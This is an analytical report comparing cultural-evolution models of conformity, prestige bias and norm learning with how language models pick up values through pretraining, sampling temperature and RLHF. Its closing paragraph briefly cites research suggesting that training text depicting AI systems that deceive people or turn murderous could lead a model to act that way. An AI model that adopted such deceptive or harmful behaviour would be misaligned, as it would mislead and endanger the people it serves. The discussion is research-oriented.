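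Conformist transmission has a stricter meaning than conformity does in everyday speech. If 60% of a society eats with chopsticks, a newcomer who has a 60% chance of using them is copying without bias. Kunst and Mesoudi call the newcomer a conformist only if that chance is above 60%. Conformist copying therefore increases the majority's share, which unbiased copying leaves unchanged.

Boyd and Richerson modelled conformity in their 1985 book, and *Model 5* of the tutorial works through their reasoning. Each learner meets three demonstrators at random, because three is the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. A number D sets the strength of conformity, from unbiased copying at D = 0 to always following the majority at D = 1.

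| Demonstrators who hold the norm | Chance of meeting such a group | Chance of adopting the norm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 3p²(1 − p) | 2/3 + D/3 |
| 1 of 3 | 3p(1 − p)² | 1/3 − D/3 |
| 0 of 3 | (1 − p)³ | 0 |

Multiplying the two chances in each row and adding the rows gives

p′ = p³ + p²(1 − p)(2 + D) + p(1 − p)²(1 − D)

The terms without D are p³ + 2p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)², which equals p[p + (1 − p)]², or simply p. The terms with D are Dp²(1 − p) − Dp(1 − p)², and they share the factor Dp(1 − p). Together,

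p′ = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative below it, so the majority's share grows. For the dinner gift with D = 0.3, the share rises to 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 ≈ 0.725. Even with D = 1 it reaches only 0.784, because some learners meet two people who never bring gifts. These effects come from a single round of copying, and they compound if each generation learns from the last.

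Kunst and Mesoudi use a different formula, in which the learner sees the whole population instead of three people:

P = p^f ÷ (p^f + (1 − p)^f)

At f = 1, this is unbiased copying. At f = 2, which they call moderately strong conformity, the probability of the dinner gift rises to 0.49 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.845.

Most questions of conduct have more than two answers, which changes what counts as a majority. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, extended the three-demonstrator model to any number of variants. Variant i then changes to

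pᵢ′ = pᵢ + D·pᵢ(pᵢ − S), where S is the sum of the squares of all the shares

Suppose 40% of texts recommend wine, 30% flowers and 30% nothing. S is 0.34, so with D = 0.3 wine's share rises slightly, to 40.7%, although most texts do not recommend it. A researcher who sorted the same texts into "wine" and "not wine" and used the two-variant formula would predict a fall to 38.6%. Anyone who tests a language model for conformity therefore has to decide first which answers count as separate variants.

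Prestige bias concerns who holds the norm. The simplest way to represent it is a weighted average, in which demonstrator i has a weight wᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if that person holds the norm and 0 if not:

p′ = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

With equal weights this is p again. If everyone who holds the norm has weight 1 + s and everyone else has weight 1, it becomes p(1 + s) ÷ (1 + sp). This is the formula in *Model 4* of the tutorial, where learners prefer to copy people with high payoffs and s is the extra payoff a useful trait gives its owner.

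The weighted average does not specify what sets the weights. *Formalising prestige bias* compares weights based on a demonstrator's own features, such as appearance or job title, with weights based on how people behave towards the demonstrator, such as how much attention they give. The two kinds can have different effects on how a culture changes. The wise women of Yasawa, whom other villagers named as knowledgeable, fit the second kind better.

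The formula also covers content bias, because a learner who likes the idea of bringing gifts produces the same p′ as one who likes the people who bring them. *Model 4* states that the two can generate almost identical curves. Researchers disagree about whether even conformity leaves a distinctive trace. Denton and colleagues describe simulations in which content bias and a preference for certain demonstrators each produced the S-shaped curve that researchers associate with conformity. When other researchers reran the simulations with different assumptions, the S-shape disappeared under content bias and mostly disappeared under demonstrator preference.

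### What next-token prediction rewards

Now suppose a network in pretraining reaches the words "Should a dinner guest bring a gift?" and the next token is either "yes" or "no". In the training text it is "yes" with frequency p. The network gives "yes" a probability q. Its penalty is −log q when the writer put "yes" and −log(1 − q) when the writer put "no", so its average penalty, the cross-entropy, is

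L(q) = −p·log q − (1 − p)·log(1 − q)

To find the lowest point, take the slope with respect to q:

dL/dq = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q)

The slope is zero when p(1 − q) = q(1 − p), which simplifies to q = p. The slope is negative below that point and positive above it, so q = p is the minimum. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general result that cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data. An ideal base model is therefore an unbiased copier, which recommends the gift 70% of the time.

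Conformity raises the average penalty for such a network. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.611 at q = 0.70, 0.677 at q = 0.845 and 1.389 at q = 0.99. A network that was certain of "yes" would incur an infinite penalty at the first "no". But mild conformity adds little: the penalty at q = 0.725 is only about 0.0015 higher than at q = 0.70, so a network that has not finished learning could easily have a q that far from 0.70 in either direction.

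The result applies to each context separately. Suppose two thirds of the texts are etiquette columns, 90% of which express the norm, and one third are comic novels, 30% of which do. The overall share is still 70%, but an ideal model produces "yes" 90% of the time when continuing a column and 30% of the time when continuing a novel. The opening words therefore determine which demonstrators the model copies. An assistant's recommendations may then depend heavily on whose writing its dialogue format most resembles.

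Unbiased copying of text also gives more weight to people who write more, because pretraining counts tokens. A person who writes a hundred pages counts a hundred times as much as a person who writes one. If half the population believes in dinner gifts and writes twice as much about them as the other half, the formula from *Model 4* with s = 1 gives the norm 67% of the text, and the network reproduces that share.

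Real base models come fairly close to the ideal on questions with known answers. Researchers measure this as calibration. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives 70% probability are right. Calibration is unsurprising for a single token such as "yes", but most answers can be worded in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and compared the size of the largest group with how often it was correct.

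Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why calibration should extend to meaning. If a network is 70% confident on a class of questions but right on only 60% of them, it could lower its penalty by giving its most probable answers slightly less probability. Pretraining should make such an easy improvement, provided the network can predict roughly which answer it will give. They proved one step of this argument and weaker versions of the rest, then tested four families of models, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights, on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Post-trained models were not reliably well calibrated either.

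The experiment supports the mechanism, but it used questions with correct answers and averaged calibration over many of them, so it does not measure whether base models reproduce the frequency of any particular norm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) shows that a calibrated base model must make some errors. Similarly, a base model that copies norms perfectly will express the minority view in three out of ten conversations about dinner gifts, and if 5% of the text approves of cruelty in some context, the model will approve of cruelty there one time in 20.

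### Where bias can enter

Finite capacity is one source of bias, since a network cannot store the frequency of every norm in every context. Suppose it fails to distinguish novels from etiquette columns and outputs "yes" 70% of the time for both. The overall share of "yes" is still 70%, but the share for novels has risen from 30% to 70%. Under this derivation, which is again this report's own, limited capacity makes groups more alike without favouring the majority overall, whereas a conformist would push the overall share above 70%.

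Imperfect networks can also err in the opposite direction. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes cross-entropy as a measure of coverage, since a model scores well only if it gives some probability to nearly everything people write. It also cites an earlier finding that generated text becomes less predictable as it gets longer, because the model has to continue from its own small errors. A long answer from a base model might therefore contain more eccentric views than human writing.

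Data selection comes closer to prestige bias, except that the developers choose the demonstrators. Suppose they count a tenth of the texts five times because those texts are accurate and well written, and that only 20% of this favoured tenth hold the dinner-gift norm. The other nine tenths must then hold it at a rate of 0.68 ÷ 0.9, or about 76%, for the total to be 70%. In the weighted text the share is

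(5 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.756) ÷ (5 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.78 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.557

Nobody chose these texts for their views on gifts. *Model 4* describes the same effect among people, called cultural hitch-hiking. Admirers of a successful footballer copy the player's tattoos along with the training habits, so a trait that doesn't contribute to success spreads with one that does. In the tutorial's simulation, the useless trait spreads almost as far as the useful one if the two start out closely linked. A developer who favours encyclopaedias for their facts may get a model that also copies the manners of their writers.

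A further bias arises when the model generates text. Software usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities after adjusting them with a setting called temperature, T. For a choice between two tokens,

q_T = q^(1/T) ÷ (q^(1/T) + (1 − q)^(1/T))

This is Kunst and Mesoudi's conformity formula with f = 1/T. They don't discuss language models, so the comparison is this report's own. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the probability of the dinner gift rises from 0.70 to 0.845, which is higher than even the strictest conformist would reach in the three-demonstrator model. At a share of 0.70, the mild conformist with D = 0.3 corresponds to a temperature of about 0.87.

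However, temperature acts on tokens, not norms. Suppose writers who favour gifts begin their answers with seven different words, each with probability 0.10, while those who don't all begin with the same word, with probability 0.30. At T = 0.5 the weights are 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 and 0.09, so the share of answers favouring gifts falls from 70% to 44%. Low temperature favours the most common wording, which raises the share of the most common norm only when the wordings are equally varied on both sides.

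### How post-training can amplify a majority

Post-training can have a far larger effect than any of these. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a second network, which developers train to predict which of two answers human raters prefer. A penalty with strength β discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that if a share r of raters prefers an answer y to its only rival, the best the model can do under this objective is

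π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · r^(1/β)

where π_ref(y) is the probability before this training. Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80% of raters prefer an answer that started out level with its rival, β = 0.1 takes it to 99.9999%.

In the dinner gift example, suppose the base model recommends the gift 70% of the time and β = 0.1. If raters are evenly split, the rate stays at 70%. If 70% of raters favour the gift, the trained model recommends it 99.99% of the time, and if only 40% do, the rate falls to about 4%. A majority of raters can therefore easily override a majority of writers. These figures describe the optimum, and actual training may stop well short of it, but they strongly support the developmental analogy for any question that raters were asked about.

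Slocum and colleagues regard some of this sharpening as useful. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and much of the disagreement was probably random error, which favouring the majority helps to cancel. They built a training method with separate settings for variety and for closeness to the starting model, so developers can partly choose how conformist an assistant is at this stage. The method worked best somewhere between the usual sharpening and exact proportional representation.

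Raters may also bring back the majority of the training text, because people tend to prefer what sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and found that raters gave higher marks for helpfulness to the one that a base model considered more probable. If α is the strength of this preference, then among answers of equal merit the RLHF optimum is

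π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Whenever α is positive, γ is above 1 and the more common answer becomes more probable. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, and the probability of the more common answer in the dinner gift example rises from 0.70 to 0.845, the same as at a temperature of 0.5. Here the model conforms to the writers of its training text even though no rater was asked what most writers think.

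Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can retain the original frequencies even when its answers don't reflect them. When asked repeatedly to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. When asked for a list of states with probabilities, it gave figures close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a pretraining corpus that is only a stand-in for the text Claude learned from. Naming a state is not a moral choice, but the result resembles the gap between knowing a norm and favouring it, since the model could describe a varied distribution and still act on a narrow one. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites similar research in which models asked for a random draw collapsed to one answer, more so after each stage of post-training, but described the correct distribution without difficulty.

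Post-training can also make models overconfident for reasons unrelated to any majority. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing. An assistant that always recommends the gift may have learned to be decisive more than to conform.

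### Separating selection from distortion

The Price equation is a way to sort these sources of bias into two groups. Give each text i a value zᵢ, which is 1 if the text holds the norm and 0 if not, and a weight wᵢ, scaled so that the average weight is 1. In the form that Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, uses, the change in the average value is

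Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

The first term of the Price equation is selection, which is negative if the texts that carry more weight express the norm less often. The second is transmission, the average change from what the learner received to what it produces. Price devised the equation for biological evolution, but it is a mathematical identity and holds for any kind of learner.

Suppose a developer counts the favoured tenth five times, and a user then runs the model at a temperature of 0.5. Selection lowers the norm from 0.700 to 0.557, and the temperature then raises it to 0.613, for a net change of −0.087. Someone who compared only the original text with the model's answers would see a modest tilt against the majority and miss the conformist effect of the temperature. At a temperature of about 0.27, the two effects would cancel, and the model would seem to copy without bias.

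Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, shows how misleading such totals can be among people. He simulated singers who learn songs from five members of the previous generation. The songs grew steadily simpler in three different cases, and the averages looked almost the same in each. In the first, learners preferred teachers with simple songs. In the second, they chose teachers at random but forgot the difficult passages. In the third, they preferred teachers with elaborate songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway.

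Nettle explains that the transmission term in genetics is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA the same way whatever it encodes. Steady change in one direction is therefore good evidence of selection. This inference fails for culture, because people forget, reinterpret and improve what they learn. It also fails for language models, because temperature and post-training can alter a norm after the network has learned its frequency.

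The equation's success cannot show which analogy is the better guide to a model's values, because Frank derives from it both natural selection and gradient descent, the method of small adjustments that developers use to train networks. Selection changes the frequencies of many variants, and as the variants become nearly identical, the mathematics turns into a rule for updating a single set of weights.

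### The objection that culture is not inheritance

Nettle's more basic complaint is that culture is a system of inheritance only "metaphorically, or as an idealization". In his example, one researcher suggests a theory and another writes a draft. The first sees a flaw in it, and the second changes the theory in her next talk. Each has influenced the other several times, so neither is the ancestor. Boyd and Richerson's models avoid this problem by assuming that people acquire each trait once, from others who are not learning from them in turn. Nettle thinks this assumption may be fair for the sounds of a native language but doubts it is for moral judgements and political preferences, which people revise throughout their lives by arguing with one another.

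Pretraining fits the idealisation of one-way influence rather better than human life does, because influence runs only from writers to the network. The training text can include both sides of an argument about dinner gifts, but the network can't take part in the argument and have its own objections answered. The cultural analogy is therefore weakest for values that people reach by discussion.

Nettle's other difficulty applies fully to language models. He cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that something with too many parents has no parents at all. Every sentence a model generates depends to some degree on a vast number of documents, and researchers cannot say which of them a given piece of advice came from. Developers can still calculate the selection term, because they know how often they used each text. They can calculate the transmission term only as an average, by comparing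 the model's answers with the weighted text as a whole.

An average may be enough for the cultural analogy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most current work on cultural evolution explains only how the frequencies of beliefs and practices change over time, and the formulas for copying need only those frequencies.

### What each analogy predicts

Stated mathematically, the cultural analogy leads to two predictions. The weaker is that a base model reproduces the frequencies in its training text for each context. The stronger is that models also favour majorities or respected sources more than frequency and context explain, as people are thought to. There is no reason in the cross-entropy objective to expect this bias from pretraining itself, so if a model shows it, the first causes to check are data selection, temperature and post-training.

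Under the genetic analogy, a model's values should be proxies, tendencies that happened to correlate with success in training, much as a taste for sugar once correlated with survival. The values should then be largely the same regardless of what the text contains about dinner gifts.

Evidence that a model's values change with its training text would count against the genetic analogy, but would not distinguish the developmental analogy from the cultural one. Text is a network's only experience in pretraining, so a theory of individual learning also predicts that different text will produce different values. To tell the two apart, researchers have to change who expresses a norm while keeping its frequency fixed, or change the rewards while keeping the text fixed.

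| | Genetic analogy | Developmental analogy | Cultural analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What expressed values follow | Proxies for the training objective | Rewards and consequences that the learner met | The content, frequency and source of what others wrote |
| The norm's share of the text falls from 70% to 30% | The model describes the norm differently but recommends much the same | Advice shifts, because the text is the learner's experience, unless later rewards reverse it | Advice shifts towards 30%, or below it if the model is conformist |
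| The share stays at 70%, but respected writers now oppose the norm | No change | No change unless agreeing with those writers earns reward | Advice shifts towards the respected writers, even when the prompt gives no hint of source |
| The text stays the same, but raters reward the opposite answer | Advice shifts towards whatever earned high scores, which may not be the value the raters had in mind | Advice shifts strongly, including in similar situations | Advice shifts where raters gave feedback, and the text's norm persists elsewhere |

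## Studies of how people acquire norms and whom they copy

The prediction that models favour majorities and respected sources rests on a belief about people, and experiments support that belief only in part.

### Whether people exaggerate the majority

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines was as long as a fourth. When they answered alone, they were wrong less than 1% of the time. When actors in the room all gave the same wrong answer, people went along with it about a third of the time. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 replication with 76 students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, 59% of whom conformed at least once.

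Asch's result is the best-known evidence that people conform, but it is not evidence of conformist transmission in the strict sense. In his largest groups, there were 15 actors and one subject. If the subject's own opinion counts as a vote, the wrong answer had 15 of 16 votes, and an unbiased copier would have given it 94% of the time. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007) point out in *Conformists and Mavericks* that Asch's subjects gave it far less often. The subjects could also see the right answer, so the experiment cannot isolate how people respond to the number of others giving an answer.

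Efferson and colleagues removed that conflict. They had 70 students in Zürich choose repeatedly between "red" and "blue". One colour paid more on average, but payoffs varied so much at random that students could learn little from a single one. In each session, five students learned their own payoffs and knew nothing about anyone else. Another six or seven saw only how many of those five had picked each colour, and didn't learn their own payoffs until the end.

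Of the 40 students who had only this social information, 28 said afterwards that they had tended to follow the majority. The best estimate of D, the strength of conformity in Boyd and Richerson's model, was 0.38 for these 28. If three of the five had chosen red, such a student would choose red about 75% of the time, compared with 60% for an unbiased copier. The other 12 barely responded to how many of the five had chosen red. This cost them money, because the five were learning from their own payoffs and the majority was usually right.

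Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, report a much higher rate of conformist bias. Their 74 participants looked at between two and six lines for three seconds, picked the longest, saw what the rest of their group had picked and then answered again for money. By the paper's measure, 97% were conformist, and the bias grew with the number of lines. That makes sense, because 51% support for an option is barely above chance when there are two options but strong evidence that people prefer it when there are ten.

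But their measure was the steepness of a fitted curve, which doesn't quite match the strict definition. With six lines, a person who saw 80% of the others choose a line was almost certain to choose it. With two lines the chance was only 59%, lower than the 80% that unbiased copying would give. Part of the shortfall is because the analysis left out cases where someone had picked that line at the start and kept it. The 97% is therefore hard to compare with the figures from Zürich. The effect of adding options is more useful, since most questions of conduct have more than two answers.

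The bias is harder to find outside the laboratory. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) invited visitors to a research centre at Edinburgh Zoo to answer questions such as "What do scientists do?" on cards, in words or drawings, for a chance to win a small prize. They controlled how many of the 16 cards on display had written rather than drawn answers, and analysed 738 new cards.

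| Written cards on display | Written cards among those visitors submitted |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 25% | 61% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 75% | 78% |
| 100% | 93% |

The display clearly influenced whether visitors wrote or drew, but the relationship was close to linear, with no sign that visitors copied the majority disproportionately, as conformists would. Visitors also had a mild preference for writing. Claidière and colleagues calculate that if each display were made from the previous round's cards, writing would settle at roughly 80% even if the first display held only drawings. A slight preference for one kind of content can therefore produce a large majority even if nobody favours the majority.

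Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016), in *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, suspect that laboratory conditions create much of the conformity seen in experiments. Participants instantly get a count of everyone else's choices and often have no other information. In ordinary life, people have to gather that information themselves and weigh it against much more. Children stop following the majority when a minority seems better informed or its option is more valuable.

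Simulations by Acerbi and colleagues led researchers to doubt that an S-shaped curve indicates conformity. In one, 100 individuals copied at random from a fixed set of five. Small sets tend to be more uniform than the populations they come from, just as two coins are more likely to match than ten, so the population seemed to favor the majority disproportionately even though no individual did.

Records of real choices can show the opposite of conformity. In *Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture*, Newberry and Plotkin (2021) estimated how the popularity of a baby name affects its growth. In the United States, names given to about one baby in 10,000 grew by 1.4% a year, while names given to more than one in 100 shrank by 1.6%. France, Norway and the Netherlands had similar patterns. Parents often want a name to be distinctive, so the result may not extend to rules about theft,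 but it does show that how people respond to popularity depends on what they are copying. Newberry and Plotkin also found that rare dog breeds grew in popularity faster than common ones, and a simulation with a preference for new breeds reproduced this pattern without any dislike of common ones.

People may become alike without copying each other. Dubois (2026), in *The illusion of conformity*, simulated animals that learned by trial and error how boldly to explore. Predators were more likely to attack an animal that stood out. Across 972 combinations of conditions, about 95% of groups converged on a single level of boldness, and 28% converged on the group's starting average, as if its members had been conforming. People who each learned from experience what their neighbours punish could become alike in the same way. This would look like cultural conformity, but they would be learning from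 consequences, as in the developmental analogy.

Conformist copying therefore seems to be real but conditional. It appears when people have little other information, varies greatly between individuals, and weakens or disappears in richer settings. A forecast for language models should start by assuming unbiased copying, which the pretraining objective favours anyway.

### Whether people copy the prestigious

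Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White set out the theory of prestige bias in 2001. Learners benefit from copying the most skilled people around them, but skill is often hard to see, since a good hunter may come home with nothing for a week while a poor one gets lucky. Learners therefore look to the people whom others already watch, consult and defer to. In this theory, admirers offer deference in exchange for the chance to stay close and learn, which differs from deferring to a bully out of fear.

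Copying prestigious people is a useful shortcut only if they really are more skilled. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, reviewed the field evidence and found it mixed. When researchers asked Tsimane villagers in the Bolivian Amazon to name important men, 72% of nominations went to holders of formal positions and 2.5% to men known for their knowledge. Knowledge of medicinal plants did not predict prestige. But another study of the Tsimane found that better hunters received more respect. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, hunters with high reputations drew stronger bows, aimed better and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no sharper than other men's.

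Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that it is difficult to say convincingly whether prestige and skill go together. Asking people to name "important" men measures power as much as prestige. The Fijian research on wise women is also limited because it compared their prestige with how much other villagers thought they knew about plants, not with how much they actually knew. Jiménez and Mesoudi also suggest that people can keep their prestige after their skills become less useful. Tsimane hunters kept their neighbours' respect as hunting became less important, but influence at village meetings went to men with schooling and fluent Spanish.

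Experiments on copying itself are more favourable. In 2012 Maciej Chudek, Henrich and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds two adults. Bystanders watched one adult for ten seconds and ignored the other. The odds that children would learn from the watched adult were more than twice the odds for the ignored one. Children copied the watched adult's use of objects but not her taste in food if bystanders had watched her use objects, and the reverse if they had watched her choose food.

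*The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* describes a live online quiz in which players could answer for themselves or copy another player. The researchers defined prestige as the number of times others had copied someone, so it arose during the game without deception. They expected players to rely on prestige only when scores were hidden from them but had been visible to earlier copiers. *Formalising prestige bias* reports that players did use these counts when earlier copying had been guided by success. In *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) examine whether people limit such trust to the subject in which someone earned it or extend it to everything that person says.

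Prestige can also matter less than the situation. Tamariz's *Context congruence* reports an experiment in which people learned one way to solve a puzzle from an "expert" and another from a "peer", then had to teach one of them to someone else. They favoured the expert's method overall, but they tended more strongly to pass on whichever method they had learned in a matching situation, so someone teaching a peer leaned towards the method a peer had taught them. A language model does something similar when it continues an etiquette column differently from a comic novel.

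Prestige bias thus helps people because they have to choose whom to copy. A child has to pick one way to open a box and will do better by copying a competent teacher. A network in pretraining has to predict a foolish writer's next word as accurately as a wise one's, so it gains nothing by favoring either. It can still learn who is respected, because the text contains plenty of deference in citations, reviews and obituaries. But the theory of prestige bias gives no reason to expect the network to favor respected people's views until something in its training rewards correct answers.

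### How children recognise a rule

Learning norms involves copying particular people, but a child also has to realise that some behaviour is a rule that other people ought to follow too.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of overimitation, the copying of steps that serve no purpose. In a 2005 study by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, an adult poked a stick into the top of a puzzle box before taking a reward out of the front. When the box was transparent and the poking visibly achieved nothing, chimpanzees skipped that step but children still copied it. The children may have wanted to please the adult, thought the adult knew something they did not, or believed that this was the proper way to do it.

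Adults overimitate too, but more selectively. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copied an inefficient technique when most demonstrators used it, whether or not the demonstrators were still in the room. When equal numbers of demonstrators used the efficient and inefficient techniques, adults always chose the efficient one. They dropped the useless steps as soon as they believed the experiment was over, whereas many children in an earlier study kept performing them. The adults seem to have followed a local convention without coming to prefer it.

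Protest is better evidence that children see a rule. In 2008 Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed two- and three-year-olds how to play a simple new game, and then a puppet announced that it would play and did something else. Three-year-olds objected and corrected the puppet, often in the language of rules, while two-year-olds did so less. The puppet's mistake did not harm the children, so they had no personal reason to object.

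Three-year-olds even create rules where nobody meant to teach any. In a 2016 experiment, Marco Schmidt and colleagues had an adult perform an arbitrary action once, without any hint that it was correct. Many children later protested when someone else handled the objects differently. They inferred a norm from a single observation, so the frequency of the action cannot explain the inference.

The number of demonstrators still affects what children copy. The systematic review of conformity describes an experiment with 250 four- and five-year-olds, who relied on a majority more when learning an object's name than when learning how something worked. This makes sense because common usage determines what a word means but not how a machine works. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* found that what a group did influenced children more than a person's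 reaction to it. If models learn in the same way, a norm that many texts state but most of their characters ignore may have only a weak influence.

### Whether people inherit the ability to learn norms

Chudek and Henrich explained such findings in 2011 by proposing that people have an evolved norm psychology. Once human groups had norms and punished those who broke them, anyone slow to learn the local rules lost allies, mates or food. Natural selection then favoured children who expected rules to exist, learned them from few examples, wanted to follow them and watched for people breaking them. In this account, culture changed the genes, so that people now inherit a readiness to treat things as rules and learn the rules themselves from their culture.

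Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, thinks that people learn much of that readiness as well. In her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets*, she argued that capacities such as imitation and understanding other minds are cultural products, which children build through contact with adults who already have them. A baby learns to connect the sight of a smile with the feeling of making one partly because adults smile back. Sutton's doubt that imitation is a basic learning process is close to this view. Heyes later extended the argument to norms, which she thinks children learn to follow and enforce through general learning processes and from what people around them say about right and wrong.

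Evidence from other animals supports Heyes by showing how much general learning can do. *Beyond social learning* (Singh, Acerbi and colleagues, 2021) describes bumblebees that learn to follow other bees to flowers. Bees that have never foraged alongside others do not treat other bees as a sign of food. They learn the connection much as Pavlov's dog learned to connect a metronome with food, and they learn to avoid other bees if experimenters pair those bees with a bitter taste. In primates and rodents, learning from others activates the same reward pathways in the brain as learning alone. None of this proves that children learn norms in the same way, since bees do not enforce norms on one another.

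The children's protests fit both accounts. Three-year-olds are young enough for an inborn disposition to be plausible, but they have also heard "we don't do that" for most of their lives. A child who has met hundreds of rules could reasonably guess that a confident adult's odd action follows another one. To settle this, researchers would need to study children who grew up without correction, which no one could ethically arrange, or find very different communities in which the ability appears at different ages.

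The dispute matters for the cultural analogy because a network has no evolved social motives. If Chudek and Henrich are right, human norm learning depends on a wish to belong and a readiness to treat what people do as what one should do. A network without these motives might learn every norm in its text as a fact about people and have no tendency to favour any. If Heyes is right, the ability to learn norms is itself largely learned from experience, and a network might develop something like it from enough text about rules, breaches and apologies.

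Even if Heyes is completely right, the analogy with pretraining still has a gap. She accepts that human babies are born more tolerant of company, more attentive to faces and voices, and more responsive to approval than other apes. On her account, children learn to follow rules partly because they find smiles rewarding. A language model receives something like approval only after pretraining, when raters score its answers. Both accounts therefore give some reason to expect post-training to matter more for a model's values than the amount of text about norms would suggest.

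*Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues, 2026) tested how simple the necessary motive could be. The simulated learners explored a grid for rewards, at first alongside an expert and then alone. Some tended to move towards the expert, while others raised the value they assigned to any action they saw the expert take. The second kind ended up with values much closer to the expert's than solitary learners did, although they did not try to guess what the expert wanted or believed.

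Among the first kind, the simplest learners did worse than solitary learners once the expert had gone, because they had copied its movements without learning their value. The simulation thus shows that a learner can match behaviour without acquiring values. The second kind did acquire values, because the researchers had programmed them to treat whatever the expert did as better. That rule is a simple form of social motive. Next-token prediction has no such motive, and it also lacks the rewards that all the simulated learners found on their own.

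### Genes within societies and culture between them

If people need evolved motives to acquire norms, genes may influence their values more than the cultural analogy implies. Two kinds of estimate appear to conflict on the size of this influence.

The first compares societies. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath took answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about matters such as family, religion and work, and measured how far neighbouring countries differed. Their statistic was

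F_ST = variance between groups ÷ total variance

which is 0 if the groups have the same mix of answers and 1 if everyone agrees within each group but the groups disagree. For the survey answers it averaged about 0.08. For genes it was about 0.005, so culture separated neighbours more than ten times as much as genes did. Henrich and Boyd, in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, had already asserted that genetically similar people in similar environments behave very differently because of acquired beliefs and values. The survey cannot prove that copying caused the whole difference, since neighbouring countries also differ in wealth and laws, but it leaves genes very little room to explain it.

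The second kind of estimate compares people within a society. Twins offer a way to separate teaching from shared genes. Identical twins share virtually all their genes and fraternal twins about half of those that vary between people, while both kinds usually grow up in the same home. The standard estimate of heritability, the share of variation that goes with genetic differences, is therefore

h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

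where r is the correlation between twins. If identical twins' attitudes correlate at 0.65 and fraternal twins' at 0.44, heritability is 0.42.

Twin studies usually attribute between 30% and 60% of the variation in social and political attitudes to genetic differences. In 2014 Peter Hatemi and colleagues combined nine studies from five democracies, with more than 12,000 pairs of twins, and found genetic influence on nearly every measure of ideology. The method assumes that parents and friends treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal ones in ways that affect their attitudes, and critics doubt this. If they are right, the estimates are too high. But people also tend to marry partners who share their politics, which makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the formula assumes and lowers the estimates.

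The two findings do not conflict, because the genetic estimate applies only to variation within countries. An F_ST of 0.08 means that 92% of the variation in answers lies within countries. If genes account for 40% of that, they account for 0.92 × 0.40, or about 37%, of all the variation. The 8% that lies between countries can still be almost entirely cultural.

Heritability also describes how people differ among the options their society offers, not where those options came from. A genetic tendency towards caution might make one Yasawan woman keep the food taboos more strictly than her cousin, or make her wash vegetables twice if she lived in another country. Her genes would affect how closely she follows the rules in both places, but not what the rules are. A heritability estimate from one society therefore cannot predict how its members would behave if they had grown up in another.

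The comparison between societies is more relevant to language models. Copies of the same network don't differ in inherited temperament, and the nearest equivalent, the random starting weights, did not evolve to favour anything. Training the same network on the texts of two societies is like moving a newborn from one country to another. If the cultural analogy is right, the two models should recommend different conduct, even when the user doesn't say where they live.

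## Training experiments that change what the text says and who says it

Varying a language model's training text is similar to moving newborns between societies to see which norms they pick up, an experiment nobody can run on children. Researchers train the same architecture on two versions of a text and compare the results, or they keep the claims fixed and change who appears to make them. Most of these experiments use invented facts, such as a fictional person's birthplace, because facts are easy to count and check, and only a few test how a model behaves.

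### Text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

Writing about AI includes science fiction about murderous computers and research on how AI systems might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model told to be an AI assistant would act like the AI systems in its training text, so gloomy writing about AI could lead to the behaviour it describes.

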